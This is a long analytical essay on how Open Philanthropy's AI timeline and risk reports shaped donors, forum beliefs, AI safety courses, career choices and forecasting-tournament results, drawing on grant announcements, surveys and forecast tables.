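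Hindsight is a bigger problem than slips of this kind. Short timelines were much more respectable by December 2025 than in 2020, so everyone had a reason to remember having worried early or having worked with people who did. The people who replied were also far from a random sample. Most had worked with the foundation or taken its money, and Yudkowsky was a disappointed applicant. The best witnesses for his charge would be researchers who never applied because they assumed Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund someone with their views, but they are hard to identify because they never submitted an application.

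Even honest witnesses can't know what would have happened without the reports. Karnofsky can say what he believed and what he asked his staff to plan for, but he can only guess whether he would have approved a larger budget in 2021 if Cotra's estimate had been 2035. Nobody in the dispute named a grant that her estimate had produced or blocked. A memo from soon after September 2020 that compared AI with the foundation's other causes and cited her numbers would be better evidence about the budget than all of these recollections.

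## How other donors used the reports

The closest thing to such a memo came from a different donor, the Future Fund. This charity, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, announced an AI Worldview Prize in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published the probabilities behind its interest in AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade the fund to change them.

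### The Future Fund's prize

Beckstead wrote that the Future Fund's AI work depended on several very difficult judgement calls, which he thought outsiders had not examined hard enough. He considered it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more of the fund's attention, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning which of these was true would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

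| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Loss of control of AGI destroys humanity or drastically curtails its future, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

He used "AGI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as programs that could do every human job for $25 an hour or less. This is close to Cotra's definition of transformative AI. He said he would bet on either side at the odds he gave, and that the probabilities were his own and not necessarily those of his team or its funders.

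He also offered $200,000 for any new analysis that became the standard reference on one of these questions, even if it didn't change his numbers. He named five older works that would have qualified, three of them written by people at Open Philanthropy: Cotra's biological anchors report, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century".

The thresholds in the table are far apart because Beckstead thought large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. One commenter argued that moving a donor a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving them all the way, since a small shift affects few decisions and improves each only slightly. If that's right, a report can be very good and still do little for a donor whose estimate was already close to its conclusion.

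### Where Beckstead's numbers came from

Beckstead said his estimate for 2043 blended "a number of intuitive models". He began with the belief that computers will eventually be able to do what brains do. He had long believed this, but if he had to point to one article, he would choose Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computation.

Next came a prior, which is the probability one starts from before looking at the details of the technology. Beckstead favoured a family of priors known as beta-geometric distributions. He had held this view for a long time too, and thought Davidson's semi-informative priors report (2021) contained the best version. The method treats AI research as a series of trials, any of which might succeed, and lowers the estimated chance of success a little after each failure. If the first trial had a one in F chance and n trials have since failed, the chance of a success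 somewhere in the next m trials is

m ÷ (F − 1 + n + m)

Suppose that every year is a trial, that the field began in 1956, and that the first year had a one in 300 chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort and by computation. Both have grown quickly, so more trials fit into the same 16 years and the probability is higher. His central estimate across the three definitions was 8% by 2036, given that nobody had built AGI yet, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*. Beckstead quoted the 8% figure.

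He then allowed for several more decades of progress in hardware and algorithms. He was less sure that this progress would last, so he put more probability on the earlier decades than on the later ones. His view on how much computation AGI would need was roughly "I dunno", so he spread his probability evenly over every order of magnitude from what a brain uses to somewhat less than what evolution used. He said that Cotra had considered the question much more deeply and reached a similar conclusion. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had moved him far from this estimate.

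Beckstead described the result as a roughly trapezoidal curve, with a yearly probability about twice as high at the start as at the century's end and a long tail after 2100. That is enough to reconstruct the curve. If the yearly probability falls in a straight line from 2a in late 2022 to a in 2100, about 77 years later, the total is 1.5 × 77 × a. Setting this equal to his 60% gives a ≈ 0.5% a year, so the curve starts at about 1% a year. The first 20 years add up to just under 20%, which matches his figure for 2043. The same curve gives about 13% by 2036, about 26% by 2050, and a median in the early 2080s.

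| AGI or transformative AI | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior (2021) | 8% | – | 18% |
| Beckstead (2022) | about 13%, implied | about 26%, implied | 60% |
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 18% | 50% | 80% |

The figures for Davidson and Cotra come from *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which gives Cotra a slightly higher figure for 2036 than the 15% she later quoted herself. Beckstead's estimates fell between those of the two reports. He and Cotra reached a "similar bottom line" on how much computation AGI needs, but his median date was about 30 years later than hers. His 60% by 2100 matches the conservative estimate Cotra gave alongside her best guess, but her conservative estimate for 2036 is only 2%, and his was several times higher. His probability curve was much flatter than hers, as one would expect from someone who gave a lot of weight to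 a simple prior.

Beckstead wasn't deferring to Cotra or Davidson. By the time of the prize, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, which means more than 50% by 2043, past the 45% at which he would have paid $500,000. He admired her work and knew of the change, since he mentioned that her timelines had become shorter, but he stayed at 20%. Davidson's prior gave 18% by 2100, well below the 30% at which he would have paid for a change in the other direction.

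Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* influenced Beckstead more. He called its probabilities "pretty reasonable", though perhaps somewhat low at the end, and said he would probably update if someone convinced him that its premises deserved much higher or lower numbers. His curve gives AGI about a 41% chance of arriving by 2070, and 15% of that is about 6%. This is very close to Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, though the definitions differ a little. Carlsmith had warned in the report that his estimates were rough and unstable personal views.

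### How far the influence went

The highest level of influence the announcement shows is use as an input, and it shows this more clearly for Carlsmith than for Cotra or Davidson. Different probabilities for Carlsmith's premises would probably have changed Beckstead's 15%. Beckstead would still have used a prior if Davidson had never written about them, and his distribution over training requirements was so wide that Cotra's more careful version could hardly have changed it. He seems to have cited Cotra and Davidson as the best available statements of what he already thought. His beliefs may have changed in ways he didn't mention, but he gave no earlier estimate to compare with.

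Beckstead was also not an independent reader, because he had run Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for the long-term future before he joined the Future Fund. He said he cited the foundation's reports so heavily because he thought they were great work and because he was familiar with them. The second reason makes his case much less useful as evidence that the reports persuaded him. He brought to the fund a way of thinking about AI that he had partly held before the reports existed. The fund would probably have been concerned with AI under his leadership even if Cotra had never posted her draft.

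The fund did rely on Davidson's work in its general case for AI. It cited his 2021 report on explosive growth, along with work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to support the claim that advanced AI could push economic growth well above 10% a year. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had published outside reviews of that report, and that two of the five reviewers found little to disagree with. One was a forecaster, and the other was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the Future Fund. The other three were academic economists. Ben Jones thought growth of 30% a year by 2100 very unlikely, Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at "like 0% low", and Paul Gaggl accepted that it could happen but doubted that it would last.

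The same commenter also thought three reviews of the semi-informative priors report were strongly negative, and asked why none of this had changed the fund's mind. The respondent, apparently Davidson, said those reviewers mostly objected to false precision and to the use of a single probability, without saying that his number was too high or too low. One of them, Joseph Halpern, had called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. The reply is fair about the prior but less convincing about growth, where two economists thought the central conclusion was very unlikely and the respondent conceded that they put much lower odds on it than Davidson did. The sample is small, but the academic economists were harder to convince than the reviewer who worked for the fund.

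The announcement does not identify any grant that the fund made, enlarged or refused because of a forecast. AI was already one of the fund's top priorities, and Beckstead wrote that people there had spent tens of millions of dollars on the area. His statement about hundreds of millions described only what the fund would do if somebody changed its beliefs. Even then, its funding decisions would have depended on more than a probability. Another commenter listed arguments that should redirect a donor's money without changing any of the three numbers, such as that philanthropists can do little to reduce the risk, or that some other risk is more urgent.

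The prize could have tested whether new forecasts change where funders give, because the fund had committed in advance to what would count as a large change. But FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest was due to close on 23 December, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, no longer at the fund, added a note that prizes were now very unlikely to be awarded. Open Philanthropy (2023) later ran a smaller contest, which it called a "spiritual successor", and kept the question about 2043.

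### Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. It was recommending ways to reduce existential risk before any of these reports came out, as its *Existential risk summary* (2019) shows. It also wasn't independent of Open Philanthropy, which gave it a general support grant in 2018 under a heading for building up work on global catastrophes.

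Founders Pledge published its main guide to AI, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, in June 2024. The first key point is that general, highly capable AI is likely "in the next couple of decades" and possible within a few years. The summary gives no source for this and doesn't mention Cotra, Davidson or Open Philanthropy. The date can't be traced to a particular source either. It is compatible with Cotra's revised median of 2040, but the forecasting site Metaculus had also reached 2040 for its more demanding definition of AGI by October 2022, and by 2024 a newspaper reader could have arrived at a similar estimate.

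The vocabulary of the Founders Pledge guide is a good sign that Carlsmith's work shaped how the organization explained AI risk to donors. When Tom Barnes, the guide's author, presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reader asked what he meant by "advanced AI". Barnes answered that he was using it effectively to mean "transformative AI", which is Open Philanthropy's term. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch researcher, then quoted a passage from the 140-page technical version about whether "power-seeking APS systems" would permanently disempower humanity. APS is Carlsmith's abbreviation, from his report on power-seeking AI, for systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their strategic situation. Someone who came to worry about AI by another route would be unlikely to use the term, though Barnes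 may have picked it up from someone other than Carlsmith.

In that discussion, Barnett doubted that AI companies' incentives are unusually bad, that developers have only one chance to get alignment right, and that an AI with its own goals would pursue them by unlawful means. Neither he nor anyone else who replied questioned the date, which people had argued about when Cotra posted her draft in 2020. By 2024, Barnes could tell prospective donors that AI was likely within two decades without offering a supporting model, and an audience that often criticizes models did not object.

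His recommendations depend only loosely on the forecast date. He asked donors to fund global resilience, more capable governments, coordination among the major players, and technical safety research, and named one organisation to support for each. He had just spent part of the year seconded to the British government as an AI policy expert. The main lesson he drew was that governments are not prepared for the dangers AI will soon pose, which is a reason for urgency that does not depend on calculations about the brain.

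Founders Pledge has also come to AI through a concern about war. Its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* describes how rivalry between powerful states can speed up dangerous technologies and make accidents and war more likely. The introduction cites the defence analyst Richard Danzig on militaries losing control of their own technology, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, but not Cotra or Davidson. An adviser who accepts this argument can recommend AI grants without a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

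Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds. Any citations from it would not be very independent, because Open Philanthropy has made it several grants, some of them for work on nuclear weapons and pandemics. Longview's grantmaking principles, such as counting everyone equally, future generations included, and being open about its assumptions and evidence, would apply just as well if AGI were 50 years away.

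Both organisations now spread their money over several risks. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), they jointly founded a consortium on nuclear dangers in 2025 because the most promising projects in that field cost more than a single donor could pay. In the same report, Founders Pledge asks for contributions so that the fund can act quickly in geopolitical crises and make longer-term bets on institutions. A donor convinced that AI would arrive very soon might value the ability to act quickly but would have less reason to fund the longer-term bets.

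### Newer donors

Recent appeals to donors tend to take the arrival of very capable AI for granted and focus on what money could do about it. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, for example, follows a guide whose subtitle describes a philanthropic strategy "for the AGI transition". The fund gives to five areas: making AI follow instructions reliably, keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, defending against pandemics that AI could help cause, preventing the concentration of power, and supplying people and infrastructure for all of these. In 2020, a donor would have wanted to know whether there was going to be an AGI transition, and Cotra wrote her report for people asking that question.

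The OpenAI Foundation, the charitable arm of the company that makes ChatGPT, is a newcomer with a different starting point. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* justifies independent testing of models and more research on alignment by the importance of the challenge. The foundation also wants better evidence on how AI affects young people. They already use AI every day, so what can be seen in classrooms now can justify that sort of grant.

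The clearest link between a report author and new funding is through Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Davidson joined it later and is now a senior research fellow there. Forethought reports that its research led to the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. If so, the research changed a decision by someone outside Open Philanthropy, which Beckstead's announcement does not show. But the claim is Forethought's own, venture capitalists, unlike donors, expect their money back, and Forethought credits its research in general rather than anything Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy.

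## Surveys and course materials on researchers' beliefs and careers

Beckstead explained where his probabilities came from, but most people who name a date for transformative AI don't, according to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022. Its author suspected that few of them had formed their own view, and that the community's beliefs about timelines might all come from the same ten or so people. The post ended by asking readers to fill in a short survey to help identify those people.

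### Whom forum users deferred to

In a survey published in March 2023 as *Deference on AI timelines*, organisers signing as Sam and McCaffary asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. The top two answers were Cotra and the respondent's own "inside view", meaning an independent impression, and each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down, or more.

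A simple tally treats a third choice like a first choice, so Sam and McCaffary also calculated a weighted score:

score = 3 × (first choices) + 2 × (second choices) + 1 × (third choices)

Each first-place mention earns three points, and each third-place mention earns one. The order changed a little under this score, but Cotra and the inside view kept their large lead, so people were not just using Cotra's familiar name to fill the last blank.

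Sam and McCaffary then grouped answers that they thought depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Their "Open Philanthropy cluster" combined Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", the answer from people who named the report instead of a person. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second cluster, and Kokotajlo had his own. In a footnote, Sam and McCaffary say that the first cluster could have had many other names and that they intend no substantive claim by the label. The cluster's total is not a measure of the foundation's reach. The cluster may even be too narrow to capture shared arguments, since Kokotajlo's median came partly from Cotra's spreadsheet.

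This is good evidence that Cotra influenced what people on these forums believed about timelines. It is weaker evidence about her report. She had already moved her median from 2050 to 2040 by the time of the survey, and the organisers asked only for names, so a respondent who deferred to her could have held either date. Some may have trusted her without reading any of the report. (One of the model answers suggested in *When reporting AI timelines* is to admit to deferring to Cotra simply because nobody else appears to have given the question as much thought.)

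The organisers also had reservations. Respondents were self-selected and probably weren't representative of forum users, let alone of everyone whose decisions depend on timelines. A ranking of three names reveals little about how much weight a respondent gives each one. People may also distinguish differently between deferring and having their own impression, because nobody has settled how long one has to examine an argument before the conclusion counts as one's own.

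That last problem probably inflated the number of people who reported an inside view. One commenter had expected fewer such answers and guessed that people with their own view were keener to respond because having one is "cool". Another thought the results might be better described as whom people claim to defer to. One forum user later admitted that they may have written "inside view" when what they had was closer to a mix of confusion, objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years were still influencing this person, who would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been new. If that is common, deference to Cotra was more widespread than the tally suggests.

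People in this sample deferred less to surveys of AI experts and to Metaculus, the forecasting site, than one commenter had expected. They deferred more to one person than to the pooled opinion of a large group. The commenter concluded that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could probably shift the community's beliefs quite a bit.

### How one report can look like a consensus

Suppose a newcomer asks ten researchers for their median dates. Six have copied Cotra's 2050. The other four did their own work and say 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2070. The median of the ten answers is 2050, which looks like a solid majority view. But the ten answers contain only five separate opinions, and the median of those is 2040.

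If Cotra then moves her estimate to 2040, as she did in 2022, and the six follow her, the median of the ten answers drops by ten years. It looks to the newcomer as if most of the field has learned something alarming, when one person has revised one estimate. The median of the five separate opinions stays at 2040.

Deference can distort confidence as well as dates. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines* mentioned a rule that someone with no evidence of their own about a claim should multiply their odds by those of another person who gives them a probability. Suppose a newcomer starts at 50% on AI arriving by 2060, or odds of 1 to 1, and then hears 70% from five people. Each 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If the five reached their views separately, the newcomer's odds become 2.33⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five got the figure from one report, the newcomer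 should multiply only once, which gives 70%.

The post's author worried about this sort of overconfidence, and feared that the community would come to think it had the timelines question "pretty worked out". Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to pass some threshold, though he no longer remembered which one. When he asked why they believed this, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deference worked out well that time, even though more than a dozen people had been repeating one person's view.

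Formal averages can have the same problem. In a review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI gave subjective weights to five model-based estimates. Cotra's report got 0.50 and Davidson's semi-informative priors got 0.28, which left 0.22 for the other three. The weighted average gives a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Cotra's report alone contributes more than 20 of the 27 points (0.50 × 47%), so the average offers little independent check on her forecast.

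Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at Redwood Research and METR, which tests how capable AI models are, because they have much more hands-on experience with the most advanced systems. Anyone who still defers to her on timelines is therefore largely deferring to those engineers indirectly.

### What the courses taught

Many newcomers probably first encountered Cotra's forecast on a reading list. In 2021 EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, began running an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the announcement for the next round, the previous cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants read for eight weeks and met weekly in groups of four to six to discuss the material. The course later came under BlueDot Impact, which still teaches AI safety online.

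Karnofsky's summary of the biological anchors report was one of the four core readings for the first week of the January to March 2022 curriculum. At 30 minutes, it was the longest and took up more than a third of that week's reading time. According to the introduction, Cotra's report was the most comprehensive on the topic, and she concluded that the necessary training would probably be feasible within four decades, though this estimate was highly uncertain. None of the other three readings was a forecast of when AGI would arrive, so a participant who did only the required reading got one estimate of the date, written by one Open Philanthropy employee and summarised by another.

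Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI entered the course after a former participant pointed out that the required readings for the second week now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. The curriculum's designer agreed, looked for a reading that argued the point, and swapped in two sections of the report because he thought they argued it better than the alternatives. In the last week of readings, participants also read an essay by Muehlhauser on the foundation's grants for AI governance.

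Richard Ngo, who compiled the curriculum, later archived another version from 2022. By then he had moved Carlsmith's report to the optional readings, but Karnofsky's summary was still required. He advised groups not to spend too much time discussing it, because most of the course didn't depend on strong claims about when AGI would arrive. He suggested they ask instead what evidence would change their expectations. This is good advice for avoiding deference. It also suggests that he considered the date a fairly minor part of the case for working on AI safety.

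*AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, one participant's notes from the course, puts transformative AI at about 80% likely by the end of the century and says this estimate came mainly from Cotra's 2020 report. The participant also knew of Karnofsky's figure of two in three and that Cotra had since updated her forecast. He had adopted a number from the report, not just read about it, but he is one person and he volunteered the information. No one seems to have asked the other participants what they believed about timelines before and after the course.

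Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, so the course isn't an independent adopter of the reports either. Coefficient Giving has also funded many of the university groups that teach similar material.

More recent reading lists give Cotra's method less prominence. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student group's eight-week programme, covers progress towards AGI through the drivers of scaling, trends in capability and "time-horizon forecasting", which tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. This method relies on tests of existing systems and doesn't require an estimate of the computation in a brain. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, lists a 2025 fellowship that nearly copies BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Its eight weeks run from language models through oversight and interpretability to technical governance,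 and none is devoted to forecasting. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* goes straight from the technical challenge to ways of training safer models and detecting dangerous ones. In early 2022 it made sense to spend half an hour of the first week on whether AGI might come within 40 years. There may be less need for that discussion in 2026, since new students probably already use chatbots.

### What people say drew them in

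Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran its first large survey of what had led people to work on the long-term future, so that it could make better grants. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes about 200 respondents, most of whom the foundation or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Cotra posted her draft of the biological anchors report in the month the survey opened, and Rose thought most of the influences respondents reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey therefore can't show an effect of her report, or of Davidson's reports, which didn't exist yet.

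The survey is still useful as a record of what drew people into the field before the reports. Respondents first listed whatever had increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with peers of similar background and ability, and then picked the four most important items. Some named their mother or a medical degree. Among specific organisations, people, written works and discussion groups, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, writing 15% and groups 10%. Yet the works of Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer each got about as much credit as individual organisations. Writing could clearly bring people into this field, so the forecast reports had at least a chance of doing the same.

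The foundation also asked respondents directly how much each of 34 listed influences had helped or hindered them, with "slightly helped" worth one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures that used this list, but 13th or 15th when people answered without a list. The survey wasn't anonymous to the foundation, which had also funded several of the other items, and the staff who wrote up the results recommended mostly ignoring its high rank. Similarly, asking researchers "did biological anchors influence you?" would probably lead far more of them to credit the report than asking what influenced them.

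Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed the effective altruism movement the same year, with about ten times as many respondents. That survey also came too early to show much about Cotra's draft. In a forum discussion with David Moss, who works on the survey, a commenter quotes its finding that 50.7% of respondents considered 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and has recommended work on AI risk for years. But the question was about joining a movement that also funds malaria nets, so the answers reveal little about why anyone chose AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were the only factor that had, over the past year, made a majority of respondents more or less likely to stay in the movement.

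80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, when they could already have read Cotra's report or Karnofsky's essays. Among those who answered, 61% said that 80,000 Hours had been the biggest influence on their career plans, which is unsurprising given who was surveyed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, was the biggest influence for 7%. According to the summary written for the Centre, 64% found the forum influential, but that figure may include both people who read about AI timelines there and people who came for the posts on animal welfare.

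The most relevant figures come from a second survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. Asya, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that tries to get more talented people into AI safety, published them in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They named, without prompting, the four influences they considered most important to their current career path. The table shows some of their answers, which the team sorted into categories by hand.

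| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |
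| Cold Takes (Karnofsky's blog) | 5 | 2% |

Neither Cotra's report nor any of Davidson's appears in the published list, where the least common answers have five mentions each. Some of the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have meant its reports, though a grant or a job there seems at least as likely. Even if all 14 meant the reports, along with everyone who named Cold Takes, that would be 19 people, or less than 6% of the sample. Yudkowsky's writing had nearly twice as many mentions, though most of it had been around for much longer.

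The sample has serious problems. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do similar recruiting. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of programmes the foundation had funded. Both problems should favour university groups and conferences over written work. But the second should also have favoured reports by the foundation's own staff, and those were still not on the list. The survey mostly picked up influences from 2020 to 2022, so it is a fair test of the biological anchors report but not of the takeoff model, which came out in January 2023. Asya warns against treating the results as up to date, and they are now three years old.

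A report can also influence someone without making their top-four list. Someone could have read Cotra in 2021, started to expect advanced AI 20 years sooner and begun to worry, but changed jobs only after a friend invited them to a workshop. They would reasonably name the workshop. Asya speculates that people often engage with the ideas online in a detached way until an event full of others at the same stage makes them take a career change seriously.

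The career stories she collected fit this. In the eight that come with summaries, people mention Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, university reading groups, the MATS training programme and retreats. None of the summaries mentions a forecast report. Two mention Cotra, but as someone the person met. Max got to know her during an internship at Redwood Research, and she had offered him a job by the time he graduated. Ryan, who now helps lead MATS, met her and Karnofsky at a workshop in 2022. Adam joined a Harvard group reading the AI Safety Fundamentals material, so he may have come across Karnofsky's summary there, but he remembers that the people were extremely cool and that language models kept getting smarter.

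Surveys of the courses don't fill this gap because they covered other topics. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes 61 responses to a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals. The published results cover what people planned to do next, and most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Another survey in the same analysis, from early 2021, was about what was stopping people from working on AI safety. One of its organisers guessed from the timing of the responses that half had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. If so, his videos had reached many people interested in the field, but nobody asked them how they had become interested.

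All these surveys describe a small community. The same analysis reports that Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Those who hadn't are unlikely to have read a draft report on LessWrong. Whatever effect Cotra's report had on forum users' beliefs in 2022, it can't have had much direct effect on most of the researchers who were building AI.

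In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributed part of the field's growth to advanced language models, but argued that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. It cited the foundation's survey as evidence, saying that over 60% of respondents had named a specific recruitment project among the most important factors. The passage doesn't mention that 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer. The foundation and the groups it funds now attribute the field's growth to clubs, courses and career advice, though they would have every reason to claim credit for the forecasts too if they thought it was deserved.

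## Tests of whether arguments about AI risk change minds

The career surveys relied on people's memories of what had influenced them. A more direct test is to record what people believe, show them arguments about AI and ask again. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

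### Four months of paid persuasion

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants that they would write explanations of their forecasts to "persuade others to change their views". According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters and experts met only at a later stage. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

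The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about years after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes in an overview of the tournament's results on AI risk. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people who predicted this best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants therefore had a financial incentive to understand and persuade the other side, but not to be persuaded by it.

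The two groups finished far apart on AI:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which "advanced AI" exists | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

"Advanced AI" here means a single system that passes four tests, such as holding a two-hour conversation with someone trying to catch it out. The superforecasters thought a system like this would be much easier to achieve than transformative AI.

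The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side substantially changed the other's views.

The discussions had an effect, mostly among the superforecasters. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread (standard deviation) of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. On another question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% while the AI experts' spread tripled. However, only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five the second,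 so one or two people could have caused the increases.

Karger and colleagues would find the lack of movement between the camps puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This group also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

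Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the announcement. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread where replies arrive much later. Another recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that people can exchange written arguments with strangers for months without changing their minds much. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to a report by someone whose judgement they already trust, as many of the forum users who deferred to Cotra presumably trusted hers.

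The experts were also already familiar with the subject. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some had probably read Cotra's report before the tournament, so their first forecasts would already have reflected any effect it had on them.

### Cotra's report among the forecasters

Hadshar quotes from the written explanations of nine teams, two of which mention the biological anchors report. One noted that Cotra had recently moved her forecast earlier. It advised that without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people such as her and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had spent a lot of time on the question. The other pointed out that her method assumes no further major bottlenecks.

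The team that advised deference also copied out Karnofsky's probabilities and called them "very thoughtful numbers", but listed them as a reason for a lower forecast. Hadshar treats this as a labelling mistake, but the label may have been right for the 2100 forecast. The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, while Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at two in three, so a superforecaster who deferred to him would have had some reason to lower their forecast.

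Neither team recorded what it would have forecast without Cotra. But the superforecasters' answers to other questions give some idea of how much of their disagreement with her came from her model's inputs. When Hadshar reran the model with the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance of an affordable training run by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The chance was 32% with their most aggressive set of inputs and 7% with their most conservative.

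| Input after 2025 | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves, thanks to better algorithms, every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Different spending forecasts accounted for the largest part of the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters. Cotra had asked what a company might pay if it stood to gain a transformative model, whereas many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, though their question covered only image recognition up to 2030.

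The model gives about a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with Cotra's inputs and about 60% with the superforecasters'. When the institute asked superforecasters directly, defining transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in any year, they gave only a 3% chance by 2100. The different inputs explain only 18 points of this 75-point gap. The other 57 points must come from the strict definition, from Cotra's estimate of how much computation is needed (which the tournament didn't ask about) and from doubts about her whole approach. Persuading the superforecasters that spending would grow faster would probably not have led them to accept her forecast.

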